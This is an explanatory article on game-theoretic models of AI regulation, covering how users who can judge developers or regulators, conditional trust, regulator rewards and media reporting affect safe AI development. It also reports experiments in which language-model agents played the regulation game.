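# Discerning users and AI regulation: whether people who can tell trustworthy AI from untrustworthy AI make effective regulation more likely and less costly

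## The claim and the parties involved

In research on AI regulation, a discerning user is someone who can tell a trustworthy AI system, developer or regulator from an untrustworthy one and who acts on the difference. Several researchers who model regulation mathematically have argued that safety rules are more likely to work, and cost less to run, when there are enough of these users. A stronger version of the claim is that informed users can partly substitute for regulation in places that have none.

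A woman looking for an AI assistant to help her keep track of her father's medicines might find two at the same price, both of which write fluent, confident answers. One developer spent months testing its assistant for dangerous advice and fixing the problems it found. The other skipped that work and released earlier. If she can find out which assistant was tested and chooses it, the careful developer gets her subscription. If many people choose as she does, testing becomes profitable, and a regulator that wants every assistant tested has fewer firms to force into compliance. If she can't tell the two apart, she may well choose the one with more features, and the careful developer may get no return on the money it spent on testing.

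### What each party wants

The developer, meaning the firm that makes the AI system, earns revenue (B) when a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs extra (c). An unsafe developer saves that money but risks a penalty (F) if somebody enforces the rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. OpenAI, where the three then worked, has also written that many companies believe they can't be cautious because others might beat them to market. In a model of the race to build highly capable AI, which UChicago News describes in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm shifts money from safety to speed as more firms enter.

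Most industries are competitive but don't routinely produce dangerous goods. In the talk *Having our cake and eating it too*, Askell gives the usual reasons: customers avoid bad products, courts make firms pay for damage, and regulators set rules. These pressures can be too weak when buyers know much less than sellers. Users who can tell trustworthy AI from untrustworthy AI would directly strengthen the pressure from customers. The claim is that they would also make effective regulation more likely and less costly.

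A regulator needs money and scarce expertise to monitor developers properly (k, the enforcement cost). It also gains something when people use AI (R, the regulator's benefit), for example because a tax on AI sales pays its budget. If users adopt AI regardless, a regulator can collect R and save k by doing its job badly. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, think this is most likely where governments hand enforcement to private audit firms. That creates a principal-agent problem, in which the party doing the work has its own aims and the party that hired it cannot see everything it does. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that R is tied to adoption. An agency funded by general taxation would lose nothing directly if users stopped using AI.

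Users want the benefit of a good system without the harm of a bad one. Checking a system, by reading its safety report or verifying its answers, takes time, and after a run of good experiences users are tempted to stop because the effort seems wasted. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this temptation. In the model, users who trust completely allow developers to shift more and more risk onto them.

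### Trust, trustworthiness and adoption

The argument depends on distinguishing trustworthiness, trust and adoption, which people confuse in everyday speech. A system or institution is trustworthy if it does what the people relying on it need, whether or not they believe it does. Trust is a user's readiness to rely on it, and adoption is use. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers and psychologists agree on the distinction between trustworthiness and trust. They also agree that trust depends on the task, so a person may trust an assistant with a recipe but not with a prescription.

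People can adopt AI without trusting it much. They may have to rely on a system they rate poorly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. This can happen when an employer chooses the software. Surveys find that many more people use AI than trust it. In Quinnipiac University's poll of 1,397 American adults, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51 percent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21 percent thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, surveyed people in 47 countries and found that 66 percent used AI regularly and 46 percent were willing to trust it. Use and trust were both higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but in each group use exceeded trust by around twenty percentage points.

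The gap, which one of the Quinnipiac researchers called a contradiction, need not be one, since a person can sensibly use AI for research and check what it produces. But the developer still earns B when wary users adopt, so these users put no financial pressure on anyone. Low trust in a survey is therefore poor evidence that discernment is affecting the market.

The models define trust differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Alalawi and colleagues treat trusting a system and adopting it as a single decision. Bashir and colleagues object that trust influences adoption but is not the same thing, and they define trust as checking less often. This definition is practical because an observer can measure trust by watching whether a user verifies an answer or looks up how auditors examined the system.

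### What users can be discerning about

Discernment requires both the ability to recognise safer AI and the willingness to choose it. A user who recognises the safer assistant but takes the riskier one because it is faster gives a developer no reason to spend c. Neither does a user who would pay for safety but judges it by how friendly the interface is.

Users can also differ in what they judge. They can judge the product by testing its answers, the developer by its record and by what others find out about its practices, or the regulator by whether it examines products properly before approving them. The "discerning users" in the title of *Trust AI Regulation?* judge the regulator. They adopt AI only when they know that the regulator enforces its rules, a policy called conditional trust, and they do not judge the product separately.

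Which developers get rewarded depends on whether users have good information about developers or about regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of a game in which users follow the advice of journalists and other commentators. In one version the commentators investigate developers, and in the other they investigate regulators. If a careful developer works under a lazy regulator, users with good information about developers adopt its product. Users with good information about regulators refuse it, so the developer has paid for safety and sold nothing. If a cheating developer works under a diligent regulator, users who are informed about developers stay away, while those who are informed about regulators adopt the unsafe product because they trust the regulator to have dealt with it. The regulator fines the developer, but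 the users still bear the harm.

### Two claims and four premises

The claim that discerning users help regulation has two parts. The first is that they make effective regulation, meaning rules enforced well enough for developers to comply, more likely. The second is that they make it less costly, in that a given level of compliance takes fewer inspections or smaller penalties. One part can be true without the other. Users who abandon lax regulators may push those regulators into enforcing, which makes effective regulation more likely but also raises public spending on it. Users who avoid unsafe products may save the regulator money, but they spend their own time checking, and a full account of the cost has to include that time.

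Both claims rest on the same premises:

1. Users can tell safe from unsafe. AI safety may be a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.
2. They act on what they know, even when the safer product is slower, dearer or less agreeable.
3. Their choices reach the people who decide on safety. A nurse may see that the hospital's assistant is unreliable, but the purchasing office signs the contract.
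4. The harm falls on users. Somebody who chooses carefully to protect herself has no such motive to protect strangers.

The models mostly assume these premises instead of testing them. Alalawi and colleagues make the regulator's reputation public before the user decides. In their game, and in those of Balabanova and colleagues and Bashir and colleagues, an unsafe system harms only the user who adopted it. Users who protect themselves therefore prevent all the harm their adoption could do. This makes discernment look more powerful than it would be for, say, an AI system that helps its user attack other people's computers.

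### Where the claim comes from

The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual, simpler model of trust in AI. In *The stuff we swim in*, an essay in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Powers, Linnyk and colleagues (2023) describe that model as a triangle of regulator, developer and AI system. The regulator makes rules and certifies products, and users trust the product because they trust the people behind it. The essay borrows the name "proxy trust" for this arrangement, and calls the triangle a "fairy-tale model" because it ignores the possibility that developers and regulators have their own aims, which may not be good for users.

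Powers and colleagues grant that regulation works where things change slowly, and cite the link between compulsory vehicle inspections and road accidents. Their counterexample is the CumEx affair, a European tax fraud in which the authorities spotted the loopholes only after traders had begun exploiting them. They argue that AI changes fast enough to create a "law lag" between a technology and the rules for it, which firms can fill with superficial claims about their ethics. They want citizens to be taught about AI, with more emphasis on its uses and ethics than its algorithms, and they want a stronger press and stronger universities. These changes would win back some of the influence that technology companies have taken over and let regulation work as intended. They also warn that education may mostly reach people who already have money and schooling, leaving everyone else as exposed as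 before.

The essay argues persuasively that regulation by itself can fail, but it offers much less support for the idea that better-informed users would prevent that failure. It borrows from physics, treating culture, knowledge, nature, power and technology as fields that exert forces on individuals, and it proposes equations for this but does not solve them. It gives no evidence that an educated public has made any regulator do its job better.

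Alalawi and colleagues, who include Powers, built a solvable model by starting from the triangle and adding users as a party with choices to make. They released a preprint in 2024. The final version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), went online that July in a volume of *Applied Mathematics and Computation* dated January 2026. Its main result is that conditional trust leads to effective regulation and safe development if enforcement does not cost too much. The work has since become part of a larger programme. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the interplay of firms, users and regulators among six directions for research.

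### How the models work

The method is evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animal behaviour. The modeller first assigns payoffs, which are numbers for what each party gains or loses under each combination of choices. Firms and people tend to copy others in the same position who do better, without having to work out the best move themselves, so successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out. The modeller then looks for stable states, which are mixes of behaviour that a population returns to after a small disturbance.

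Developers here have two strategies, safe and unsafe. Suppose for now that every user adopts. In one set of simulations Alalawi and colleagues put B at 4, c at 0.5 and F at 1.5, in arbitrary units. A developer then earns:

| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does not enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe developer | 2.5 | 4 |

If one regulator in five enforces, an unsafe developer's payoff averages 3.7 (a fifth of 2.5 plus four fifths of 4) and a safe developer gets 3.5, so unsafe development spreads. If half of them enforce, the unsafe average drops to 3.25 and safe development spreads instead. The two strategies break even when one third of regulators enforce, which is the cost of safety, c, divided by the penalty, F. A lower safety cost or a heavier penalty would reduce that fraction.

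Imitation in the model is noisy. A developer earning *a* copies a randomly chosen rival earning *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(b − a))), where β sets how strongly earnings affect the decision. In the simulations, β is 0.1. With half of regulators enforcing, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one switches with a probability of 50.6 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for a safe developer that meets an unsafe one. This small difference accumulates over many meetings.

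At that level of enforcement, a market in which every firm develops safely is stable. If a few firms switch to unsafe development, they earn 3.25 while the rest earn 3.5, so they eventually copy the others and switch back. If every firm is unsafe, the market is unstable because the first firm to try safety earns more than its competitors, and some of them copy it.

Regulation can fail when too few people use AI. The developer pays for safety whether or not anyone uses its product, but in this model it faces a penalty only if the product is in use. If half of users adopt, two thirds of regulators must enforce the rules for safety to break even. If fewer than a third adopt, even enforcement by every regulator is not enough at this penalty.

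The simulations use 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators. In reality, only a handful of firms build the most capable AI systems, and a country may have a single regulator for them, so "a third of regulators" is easier to understand as a one-in-three chance that an unsafe developer faces proper enforcement. The game also simplifies the choice of the woman with the two assistants. She would meet one developer at random and either adopt its product or go without, with no option to choose a safer rival. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

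Regulators also copy one another. If developers are behaving well and undiscerning users adopt AI regardless of what the regulator does, a regulator earns the full revenue R whether or not it bears the enforcement cost k. With R at 4 and k at 0.5, a regulator that enforces keeps 3.5 and an idle one keeps 4. Idleness therefore spreads, and once fewer than one in three regulators enforce, unsafe development becomes profitable again. If users made their trust conditional on enforcement, idle regulators would lose the revenue from adoption.

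## Users who judge the regulator

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies for idle regulators. In one, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. The other is conditional trust.

### Why regulators stop enforcing

Let x be the share of users who adopt AI, y the share of developers who make it safe, and z the share of regulators who enforce. In the simulations, a safe system is worth 4 to the user who adopts it, and an unsafe one is worth ε times as much. With ε at 0.2, unsafe AI is worth 0.8, which is still better than no AI. With ε at −0.1, the user loses 0.4 by adopting unsafe AI.

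In the version of the model for very large populations, a strategy spreads in proportion to how much more it earns than the alternative. The share of regulators who enforce, for instance, grows at a rate of z(1 − z) times the advantage of enforcing. The advantages are:

- for a user, adopting over refusing: 4(y + ε(1 − y))
- for a developer, safe over unsafe: Fxz − c
- for a regulator, enforcing over staying idle: −k − vx(1 − y)

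The new symbol, v, is what a regulator spends to punish an unsafe developer, and the simulations set it to 0.5. The regulator's advantage from enforcing is negative whatever users and developers do, because enforcement always costs k, plus v when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. The penalty F does not appear in the expression, so a government that doubled its fines would give regulators no new reason to impose them.

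Enforcement therefore dies out. Without it, a safe developer is worse off than an unsafe one by c, so safety dies out too. If unsafe AI still benefits users overall, everybody ends up using it. If it does net harm, users leave, and the market ends with no adoption, safety or enforcement.

The table shows what a regulator earns under each arrangement when R is 4, k is 0.5, and every user is willing to adopt.

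| | Regulator enforces | Regulator stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, developers safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| No reward, developers unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Reward of 2 per catch, developers safe | 3.5 | 4 |
| Reward of 2 per catch, developers unsafe | 5 | 4 |
| Conditional trust, developers safe | 3.5 | 0 |
| Conditional trust, developers unsafe | 3 | 0 |

A reward makes enforcement the better choice only while developers are unsafe. Conditional trust makes it the better choice either way.

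### Paying regulators to catch unsafe developers

Suppose the government pays a regulator W for each unsafe developer it catches. The advantage of enforcing becomes (W − v)x(1 − y) − k. If everyone adopts AI and every developer is unsafe, the regulator benefits from enforcing only when W exceeds k + v, so a smaller reward has no effect. With these numbers, k + v is 1.

A larger one works for a while. Regulators start to enforce, and developers respond by building safely. Regulators then have nobody to catch but still pay k every time they monitor, so they stop. Once developers can cut corners without being caught, more of them do, until catching them is profitable again.

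When W is 2, a regulator gains 1.5 from each unsafe developer it catches, after subtracting the cost of punishing. Enforcing breaks even when 1.5 times the unsafe share of developers equals 0.5, which happens when one third are unsafe and two thirds comply. Developers break even when one third of regulators enforce. The rates of compliance and enforcement cycle around these values without settling, but over a full cycle they average exactly two thirds and one third.

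Heavier penalties would not improve average safety here, because the compliance rate at the centre of the cycle, 1 − k/(W − v), does not depend on the penalty F. If the government doubled F to 3, regulation would get cheaper because only a sixth of regulators would enforce on average, but compliance would stay at two thirds. To raise compliance, the government has to make monitoring cheaper or catching violators more lucrative. With W − v at 5, average compliance would be 90 percent.

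All this assumes that users keep using AI. They may stop if unsafe AI harms them for a while, and without users, regulators catch no unsafe developers and there are no rewards. Alalawi and colleagues therefore claim only that rewards produce "some level" of safe development and trust, and only if the technology is not too risky.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, found a similar weakness in a more detailed model of private regulators. In the model, AI companies race to bring a product to market and can move faster by skipping safety. The law requires each company to hire a private regulator. A good regulator detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time but earns one unit less than a cheap one, which detects nothing. Companies can see which kind they face before they decide how careful to be.

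Companies learn to behave under a good regulator and misbehave under a cheap one. Neither regulator then earns a bounty for catching unsafe companies, since the good one has no offenders and the cheap one can't find its own. A larger bounty does not help. Bova and colleagues compare the resulting complacency to that of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8.

Their alternative, which they call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator for each company it supervises and take the money back if the regulator turns out to have missed something. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose companies behave ends up with 0.2, and a cheap regulator whose companies misbehave ends up with nothing. The payment has to cover the extra cost of doing the job well, but a very large payment would also encourage strict regulation where risks are low and slow down harmless products.

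This is a better design than a bounty, but it has two gaps. First, someone other than the regulator must find out what the regulator missed, so the government still needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies. Second, if companies habitually build safely under any regulator, the cheap regulator keeps its full 1.2 while the good one keeps 0.2. Standards can then slip again, for much the same reason as in the simpler game.

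### Making trust conditional

Conditional trust addresses the problem by changing when the regulator collects revenue, R. In this version of the game, users either trust conditionally or refuse AI altogether, so a regulator that doesn't enforce no longer collects R. Without any government reward, the advantage of enforcing is therefore Rx − k − vx(1 − y).

Imagine that all users trust conditionally, all developers comply and all regulators enforce. To see whether this state is stable, it is enough to ask what one person or firm would gain by behaving differently:

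- A user who refuses AI loses a benefit of 4.
- A developer who cuts corners saves 0.5 and pays a penalty of 1.5.
- A regulator who stops enforcing saves 0.5 and loses revenue of 4.

Nobody gains by deviating, so small deviations die out. In general, the state is stable if R exceeds k and F exceeds c. Balabanova and colleagues derive the same two conditions for their game in which commentators report on regulators. They also derive a third, that commentators must gain on balance from investigating.

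If k rises to 5, an enforcing regulator loses 1 even when every user adopts, while an idle one breaks even. Regulators then stop enforcing, and conditional users stop adopting. So however discerning the public is, a regulator will not keep monitoring if it earns less from public confidence than proper monitoring costs.

Government rewards can partly make up the difference. With an enforcement cost k of 5 and undiscerning users, the reward W would have to exceed 5.5 before any regulator found it worthwhile to pursue unsafe developers. If all users trust conditionally, revenue from adoption covers most of the cost and W need only exceed 1.5. Compliance still rises and falls in a cycle, because the reward disappears once every developer complies, and enforcement then loses money again. Alalawi and colleagues find these cycles when the reward is high enough and unsafe AI is still somewhat useful.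 In their simulations, trust, enforcement and safety never become established if unsafe AI is harmful and enforcement is this expensive.

Conditional trust does more to make effective regulation likely than to reduce its cost. At these penalties, one third of regulators enforcing would be enough to keep developers honest, but under conditional trust all of them enforce, because any that stop lose their revenue. Each spends 0.5, compared with an average of about 0.22 for monitoring and punishment together in the cycle that a reward of 2 produces. With the extra spending, compliance is full rather than two thirds, and the government doesn't have to pay rewards.

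#### Getting stuck without trust

The good state can last, but so can one in which users refuse AI, developers skip safety and regulators are idle. No one in that state can do better by changing first. A regulator that starts enforcing loses 0.5 and gets nothing in return, because nobody adopts AI. A developer that starts building safely also loses 0.5 and sells nothing. A user who becomes willing to trust enforcing regulators finds none.

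The outcome therefore depends on where the market starts. If every developer is unsafe, enforcing benefits a regulator only once more than one user in seven is willing to adopt under an enforcing regulator (k divided by R − v). Developers need a stronger incentive, and even under full enforcement they benefit from being safe only when more than a third of users adopt. If most of the public has given up on AI, there may be too few potential users to give regulators or developers a reason to reform.

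Users can provide a way out. Someone who moves from outright refusal to conditional trust loses nothing while regulators are idle, since either policy means going without AI, so the number of willing users can grow by chance. When there are enough of them, a regulator gains by enforcing. For a time, those users adopt unsafe products from developers who now face penalties, and if ε is −0.1, each user loses 0.4. But with an enforcing regulator and willing users, a developer gains 1 by switching to safety, so the stronger incentive is to comply.

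This explains why Alalawi and colleagues get favourable results from their simulations, in which participants occasionally change strategy at random. With k at 0.5, conditional trust leads to trust, safety and enforcement at every level of government reward they try, whether unsafe AI is harmful or mildly useful. The random changes eventually move the population out of the bad state. We can't tell from the model how long that would take in a real market, because its time steps don't correspond to months or years.

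#### Refusing AI that would have been useful

Conditional trust can also leave users worse off. With k again at 5 and ε at 0.2, undiscerning users adopt unsafe AI and get 0.8 each, while discerning users see that regulators are idle, refuse to adopt it, and get nothing. Alalawi and colleagues report this drop in adoption.

A tourist who won't use a translation app because no competent authority has examined it is in roughly this position. The app may be poor, but she would have been better off using it. Her refusal would help if it persuaded the regulator to start work, but it can't when enforcement costs this much.

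### When some users trust blindly

The tourist would probably just use the app, but the conditional-trust game of Alalawi and colleagues doesn't include that option. Its users either trust AI only when the regulator is enforcing the rules or refuse AI entirely. Every user knows, without effort or error, whether the regulator is enforcing, and judges nothing else.

Adding blindly trusting users takes a short calculation that extends the published game. Let s be the share of users who trust conditionally, and let everybody else adopt AI no matter what. If developers comply, an enforcing regulator earns R − k. An idle one still earns (1 − s)R from the blind users. Enforcing is better if

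s > k/R

With R at 4 and k at 0.5, the required share is 12.5 percent. One discerning user in eight is enough to keep regulators working, and the other seven get safe AI without being discerning themselves. At k = 2, the required share rises to half. At k = 5, the formula gives 125 percent, so no number of discerning users would be enough.

The figure of one in eight is encouraging, but it assumes perfect information. Balabanova and colleagues allow for commentators who don't investigate and sometimes get the regulator's record wrong. Let q be the probability that the verdict users rely on is correct. An enforcing regulator then gets the custom of discerning users with probability q, and an idle one gets it with probability 1 − q. If all users follow the verdict, enforcement pays when (2q − 1)R exceeds k, which requires q to be above about 56 percent. Putting blind users back in gives

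s(2q − 1) > k/R

If discerning users judge the regulator correctly 75 percent of the time, they have to make up 25 percent of all users instead of 12.5 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, they have to make up 62.5 percent. If their verdicts are no better than a coin toss, an idle regulator attracts as many users as a diligent one, so enforcing the rules brings no reward.

#### Why discerning users may disappear

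It is harder to explain why anyone would remain discerning, because conditional and blind users get the same products when all regulators enforce and all developers comply. If finding out what the regulator does takes time or effort worth m, the conditional user's payoff is 4 − m and the blind user's is 4. Blind trust spreads by imitation whenever m is above zero. The discerning share falls below one in eight, regulators stop enforcing, and developers then stop complying.

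Free checking does not fully solve this. Suppose a few regulators have become idle while most developers are still careful. A conditional user turns down good products in those regulators' markets that a blind user would accept. Refusing is better there only if the average product is harmful, which happens when y, the share of safe developers, falls below −ε/(1 − ε). With ε at −0.1, this threshold is one in eleven, so blind users do better than conditional users until more than ten in eleven developers have turned unsafe.

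The threshold depends on how much unsafe AI harms its user. If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, conditional trust is worthwhile once more than half of developers are unsafe. If it does nine times as much harm, conditional trust is worthwhile once more than a tenth are. The woman choosing an assistant for her father's medicines is close to the second case, because one wrong dose could outweigh years of convenience, but the tourist is not. Discernment about regulators is most likely to persist where mistakes have serious consequences for the person making them, and most likely to fade for the ordinary, mildly useful products that most people use most of the time.

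The outcome after a collapse also depends on ε. If unsafe AI is still worth 0.8 to blind users, they have no reason to become careful and the market stays unsafe. If it leaves them 0.4 worse off, checking becomes attractive again provided m is below 0.4, but only after nearly all developers have abandoned safety, so a good deal of harm occurs before the market recovers.

The discerning user supplies what economists call a public good. She does the checking and goes without the products she refuses, while everyone benefits from the regulator's fear of losing her. People undersupply public goods, so it would be unwise to count on 12.5 percent of users volunteering. Bashir and colleagues study the related question of how often users choose to check a developer they deal with repeatedly.

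#### Who tells users what the regulator is doing

Most people could not name the body that examines the AI they use, let alone judge its work. Balabanova and colleagues say the earlier model left open how users would find out about that work. They propose commentators, who investigate once and inform many users, so little checking is needed per user. But commentators must also gain from investigating. In the game, an investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability that an uninformed verdict is wrong, multiplied by the sum of the reputation gained from a correct verdict and the reputation lost from a mistaken one. If an uninformed verdict has an even chance of being wrong and both amounts are 1, a commentator will spend up to 1 on investigating, and so would not carry out a thorough audit of a regulator at a cost of 5.

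How well users judge a regulator depends partly on how well the people they listen to judge it, and those people may be rewarded mainly for getting attention. Regulators could make themselves easier to judge by publishing what they tested and what they found, though a regulator that does its job badly has a strong reason not to.

Even well-informed users can find it hard to punish a bad regulator. Conditional trust gives regulators an incentive to do well because bad ones lose business. If several bodies evaluate AI systems and users can see which one approved each product, they can avoid products approved by a regulator they distrust and buy others. In a country with a single AI regulator, they would have to give up all the AI it oversees, and few people would do that to discipline an agency. The model seems to fit competing private auditors, the case that originally worried Alalawi and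 colleagues, better than a national authority.

### Language models playing the game

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the game's simulated imitators with AI agents. One agent played the user, one the developer and one the regulator. Each received a written description of the game and its payoffs, and chose without communicating with the others. All three ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The researchers used the original game's payoffs, with k at 0.5 or 5 and ε at 0.2 or −0.1, and varied the government's reward for catching unsafe developers.

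In single-round games, conditional trust made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, even with k at 5, where the theory predicts that enforcement collapses. It had the opposite effect on the Mistral Large agents. With unconditional trust and expensive enforcement, their users mostly trusted, their developers mostly chose safety, and their regulators mostly enforced the rules. When trust became conditional, the users switched to refusal, the developers to unsafe development, and the regulators to inaction, whether enforcement was cheap or expensive.

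The researchers also ran ten-round games, so that agents could respond to each other's moves. The GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while those playing users trusted little throughout. Making trust conditional lowered trust among the GPT-4o agents too, although it had raised it in a single round. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that conditional trust may damage cooperation, which would be a serious objection to the original result if the agents were a good guide to how people behave.

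In the payoff table for conditional trust with ε at 0.2, a user who trusts conditionally gets 4, 0.8 or 0, depending on what the others do, while a user who refuses always gets 0, so refusing is never the better choice. An agent that refuses anyway is responding to something other than the payoffs, perhaps the wording of the prompt or what its training data contain about regulators. Buscemi and colleagues suggest the training data as one explanation and say that it needs testing.

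The agents were also sensitive to small changes in their instructions. In further single-round games with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and harmful unsafe AI, the researchers gave one agent at a time a short personality, such as a strict regulator, a cautious developer or a user who avoids risk. In nearly all cases, the most common outcome was then that users refused to trust, developers built unsafe AI and regulators did nothing. This was true even for GPT-4o, which had trusted much more often without the personalities. A cautious developer should, if anything, have made users more willing to trust.

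The experiment is more informative about GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced, than about the public. It also bears on what might happen if organisations let AI agents choose software or help draft rules, since two agents with identical incentives could react to a regulator's record in opposite ways. The central assumption, that enough users would notice a lax regulator and stop using AI, still needs to be tested with humans. Buscemi and colleagues compare choosing a language model to choosing a population sample in an experiment with people, and they recommend more tests before anyone relies on such predictions.

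## Users who judge the developer

The woman choosing an assistant for her father's medicines would not need to know how well a regulator does its job if a reporter she trusted had investigated both developers and told her which one tested its product. In Balabanova and colleagues' game, discerning users replace regulation when commentators report on developers, but support it when commentators report on regulators.

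### How good reporting makes regulators idle

Suppose that commentators investigate developers and are always right, and that users follow their advice. With B and R at 4 and c and k at 0.5, as before, the payoffs are:

| | Developer earns | Regulator earns by enforcing | Regulator earns by staying idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe developer | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

An unsafe developer sells nothing, so developers do better by building safely whenever B exceeds c. The regulator is better off by k in both rows if it stays idle. Enforcing doesn't win it any users, because they look only at the developer, and it doesn't catch anyone, because regulators in this game punish only developers whose products are in use. Balabanova and colleagues get the same outcome in their simulations, where users adopt, developers build safely and regulators do nothing.

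When the commentators report on regulators instead, an unsafe developer under an enforcing regulator keeps its customers and pays the penalty F, so the result from the conditional-trust model returns. The conditions for safe development to last are:

| | Reports on developers | Reports on regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build safely if | B > c | F > c |
| Regulators enforce if | never | R > k |
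| Lasting outcome | adoption and safety without enforcement | adoption, safety and enforcement |

In both cases commentators must also find it worthwhile to investigate, and the condition for that is the same.

Reporting on developers gives them a stronger incentive to be safe than the fine does, because an unsafe developer loses its whole revenue of 4 instead of 1.5. Nearly any product worth selling earns more than its safety costs, whereas the fine F exceeds the safety cost c only if a government has set it high enough. Reporting on developers also works when k is 5 and no regulator can afford to enforce, or in a country that has no AI regulator. This is why the media is described as a "soft" regulator.

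The idle regulator becomes a problem if the reporting gets worse. Suppose commentators stop investigating and their verdicts become coin tosses. A safe developer then earns 1.5 on average, while an unsafe one earns 2 under an idle regulator and 1.25 under an enforcing one. Enforcement would therefore make safe development more profitable, but regulators still have no reason to start enforcing. Even if every developer is unsafe, half of their products find no user, so a regulator that receives 1 for each developer it catches and spends 0.5 on punishing it gains only 0.25 on average. That is less than the further 0.5 that enforcing costs. An agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to inspect would not behave like this, which is an argument for not tying a regulator's income to adoption.

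Balabanova and colleagues also had AI agents play the game, again using GPT-4o and Mistral Large. When commentators investigated developers, the agents playing regulators never enforced and those playing developers mostly chose safety, as the theory predicts. When commentators investigated regulators, the regulators still mostly failed to enforce, which the theory does not predict. The agents' instructions may have contributed. The paper prints one template for all its experiments, and it describes commentators as checking the developer's claims, which is wrong for the version where they investigate regulators.

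### A market without a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the regulator and models a game between developers and users only. Users choose among four policies. They can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free source whose verdicts are random, with even odds, or pay a cost m to follow a reliable source that is right with probability q.

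Only users of the last kind give developers a reason to be safe. Those who always adopt buy from safe and unsafe developers alike, those who never adopt buy from neither, and those who follow the free source buy from each half the time. A user of the reliable source adopts a safe product with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q, when the source has wrongly cleared it. If s is the share of such users, a safe developer earns s(2q − 1)B more than an unsafe one, and safety pays if

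s(2q − 1)B > c

This has the same form as the condition for keeping regulators at work, with the developer's cost and revenue in place of the regulator's. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues set B at 0.4 and q at 0.9 in their main examples, with c at 0.1 or 0.2. The discerning share then has to exceed about 31 percent when safety takes a quarter of revenue, and about 63 percent when it takes half. Changing the accuracy gives:

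| Accuracy of reports (q) | Share needed if c = 0.1 | Share needed if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% | 63% |
| 75% | 50% | impossible |
| 60% | impossible | impossible |

These figures would be hard to meet, but when safety takes up less of a developer's revenue, as in the earlier games (c of 0.5 and B of 4), 16 percent of users would be enough at 90 percent accuracy. The case for relying on users therefore depends heavily on that share of revenue. In the simulations, developers gave up on safety once c passed roughly 0.25. By the formula, safety could still be profitable up to a c of 0.32, but only if every user followed the reliable source.

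#### Why success leads to blind adoption

Users follow the reliable source only when its reports are worth the fee. In one example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and pays 0.05 for reliable reports. If the reports are 90 percent accurate, paying for them is the best policy only when between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. The user does better to refuse AI if fewer are safe, and to adopt every product without paying for reports if more are.

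Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find that this produces cycles. At first, informed users become more common, and developers respond by building safely. Then blind adopters, who get nearly the same products without paying for the reports, begin to replace the informed users. Unsafe developers exploit the blind adopters until the reports are worth buying again. The market corrects itself only after many users have adopted unsafe products.

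The range in which anyone would pay for reports narrows when they are more expensive or less accurate. If the fee doubles to 0.1, the range shrinks to between about 41 and 82 percent. If accuracy falls to 75 percent and the fee stays at 0.05, it is about 50 to 79 percent. So when reports are less accurate, fewer users pay for them, and each user who does has less effect on developers.

#### Why some markets collapse

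As in the conditional-trust game, the market can also get stuck with only unsafe developers and no users, because nobody gains by changing first.

Small differences at the start can change a market's outcome. In one pair of runs, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues set c at 0.2 and divided users equally among the four policies. The market went into cycles when half of developers were safe at the start, but collapsed when 45 percent were. In the second run, too few users followed reliable reports to stop developers from abandoning safety, and safe products became so scarce that the reports were no longer worth buying.

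They then tried 1,172,286 starting points, evenly spaced over the possible mixes of behaviour, and 38.6 percent led to collapse. Informed users can therefore fail to establish safety even where they could have sustained it. The 38.6 percent is not the chance that a real market would fail, because nobody knows which starting points resemble real markets.

Populations can recover from collapse. One set of simulations, with c at 0.1, had 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a new policy at random. Populations that began with every developer unsafe and every user refusing AI consistently escaped that state.

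### What the media can find out

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give three examples of press coverage changing what a company did. In May 2024 Google's search engine began offering AI-written answers, one of which recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media and then in the press, and Google adjusted the feature. Apple apologised and made the review of Siri recordings opt-in after *The Guardian* reported that contractors had been listening to them. After an investigation by Vox, OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it.

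The examples show that publicity can change a company's behaviour, but they don't show users switching to a safer product, which is how developers come under pressure in the model. The companies may have acted because they were worried about their employees, their investors or new laws. The cases also differ in how hard the problem was to find. Anyone could see that putting glue on pizza was bad advice, but Vox relied on leaked documents. Skipped safety tests are more like the problem Vox reported, and a reporter may never learn about them.

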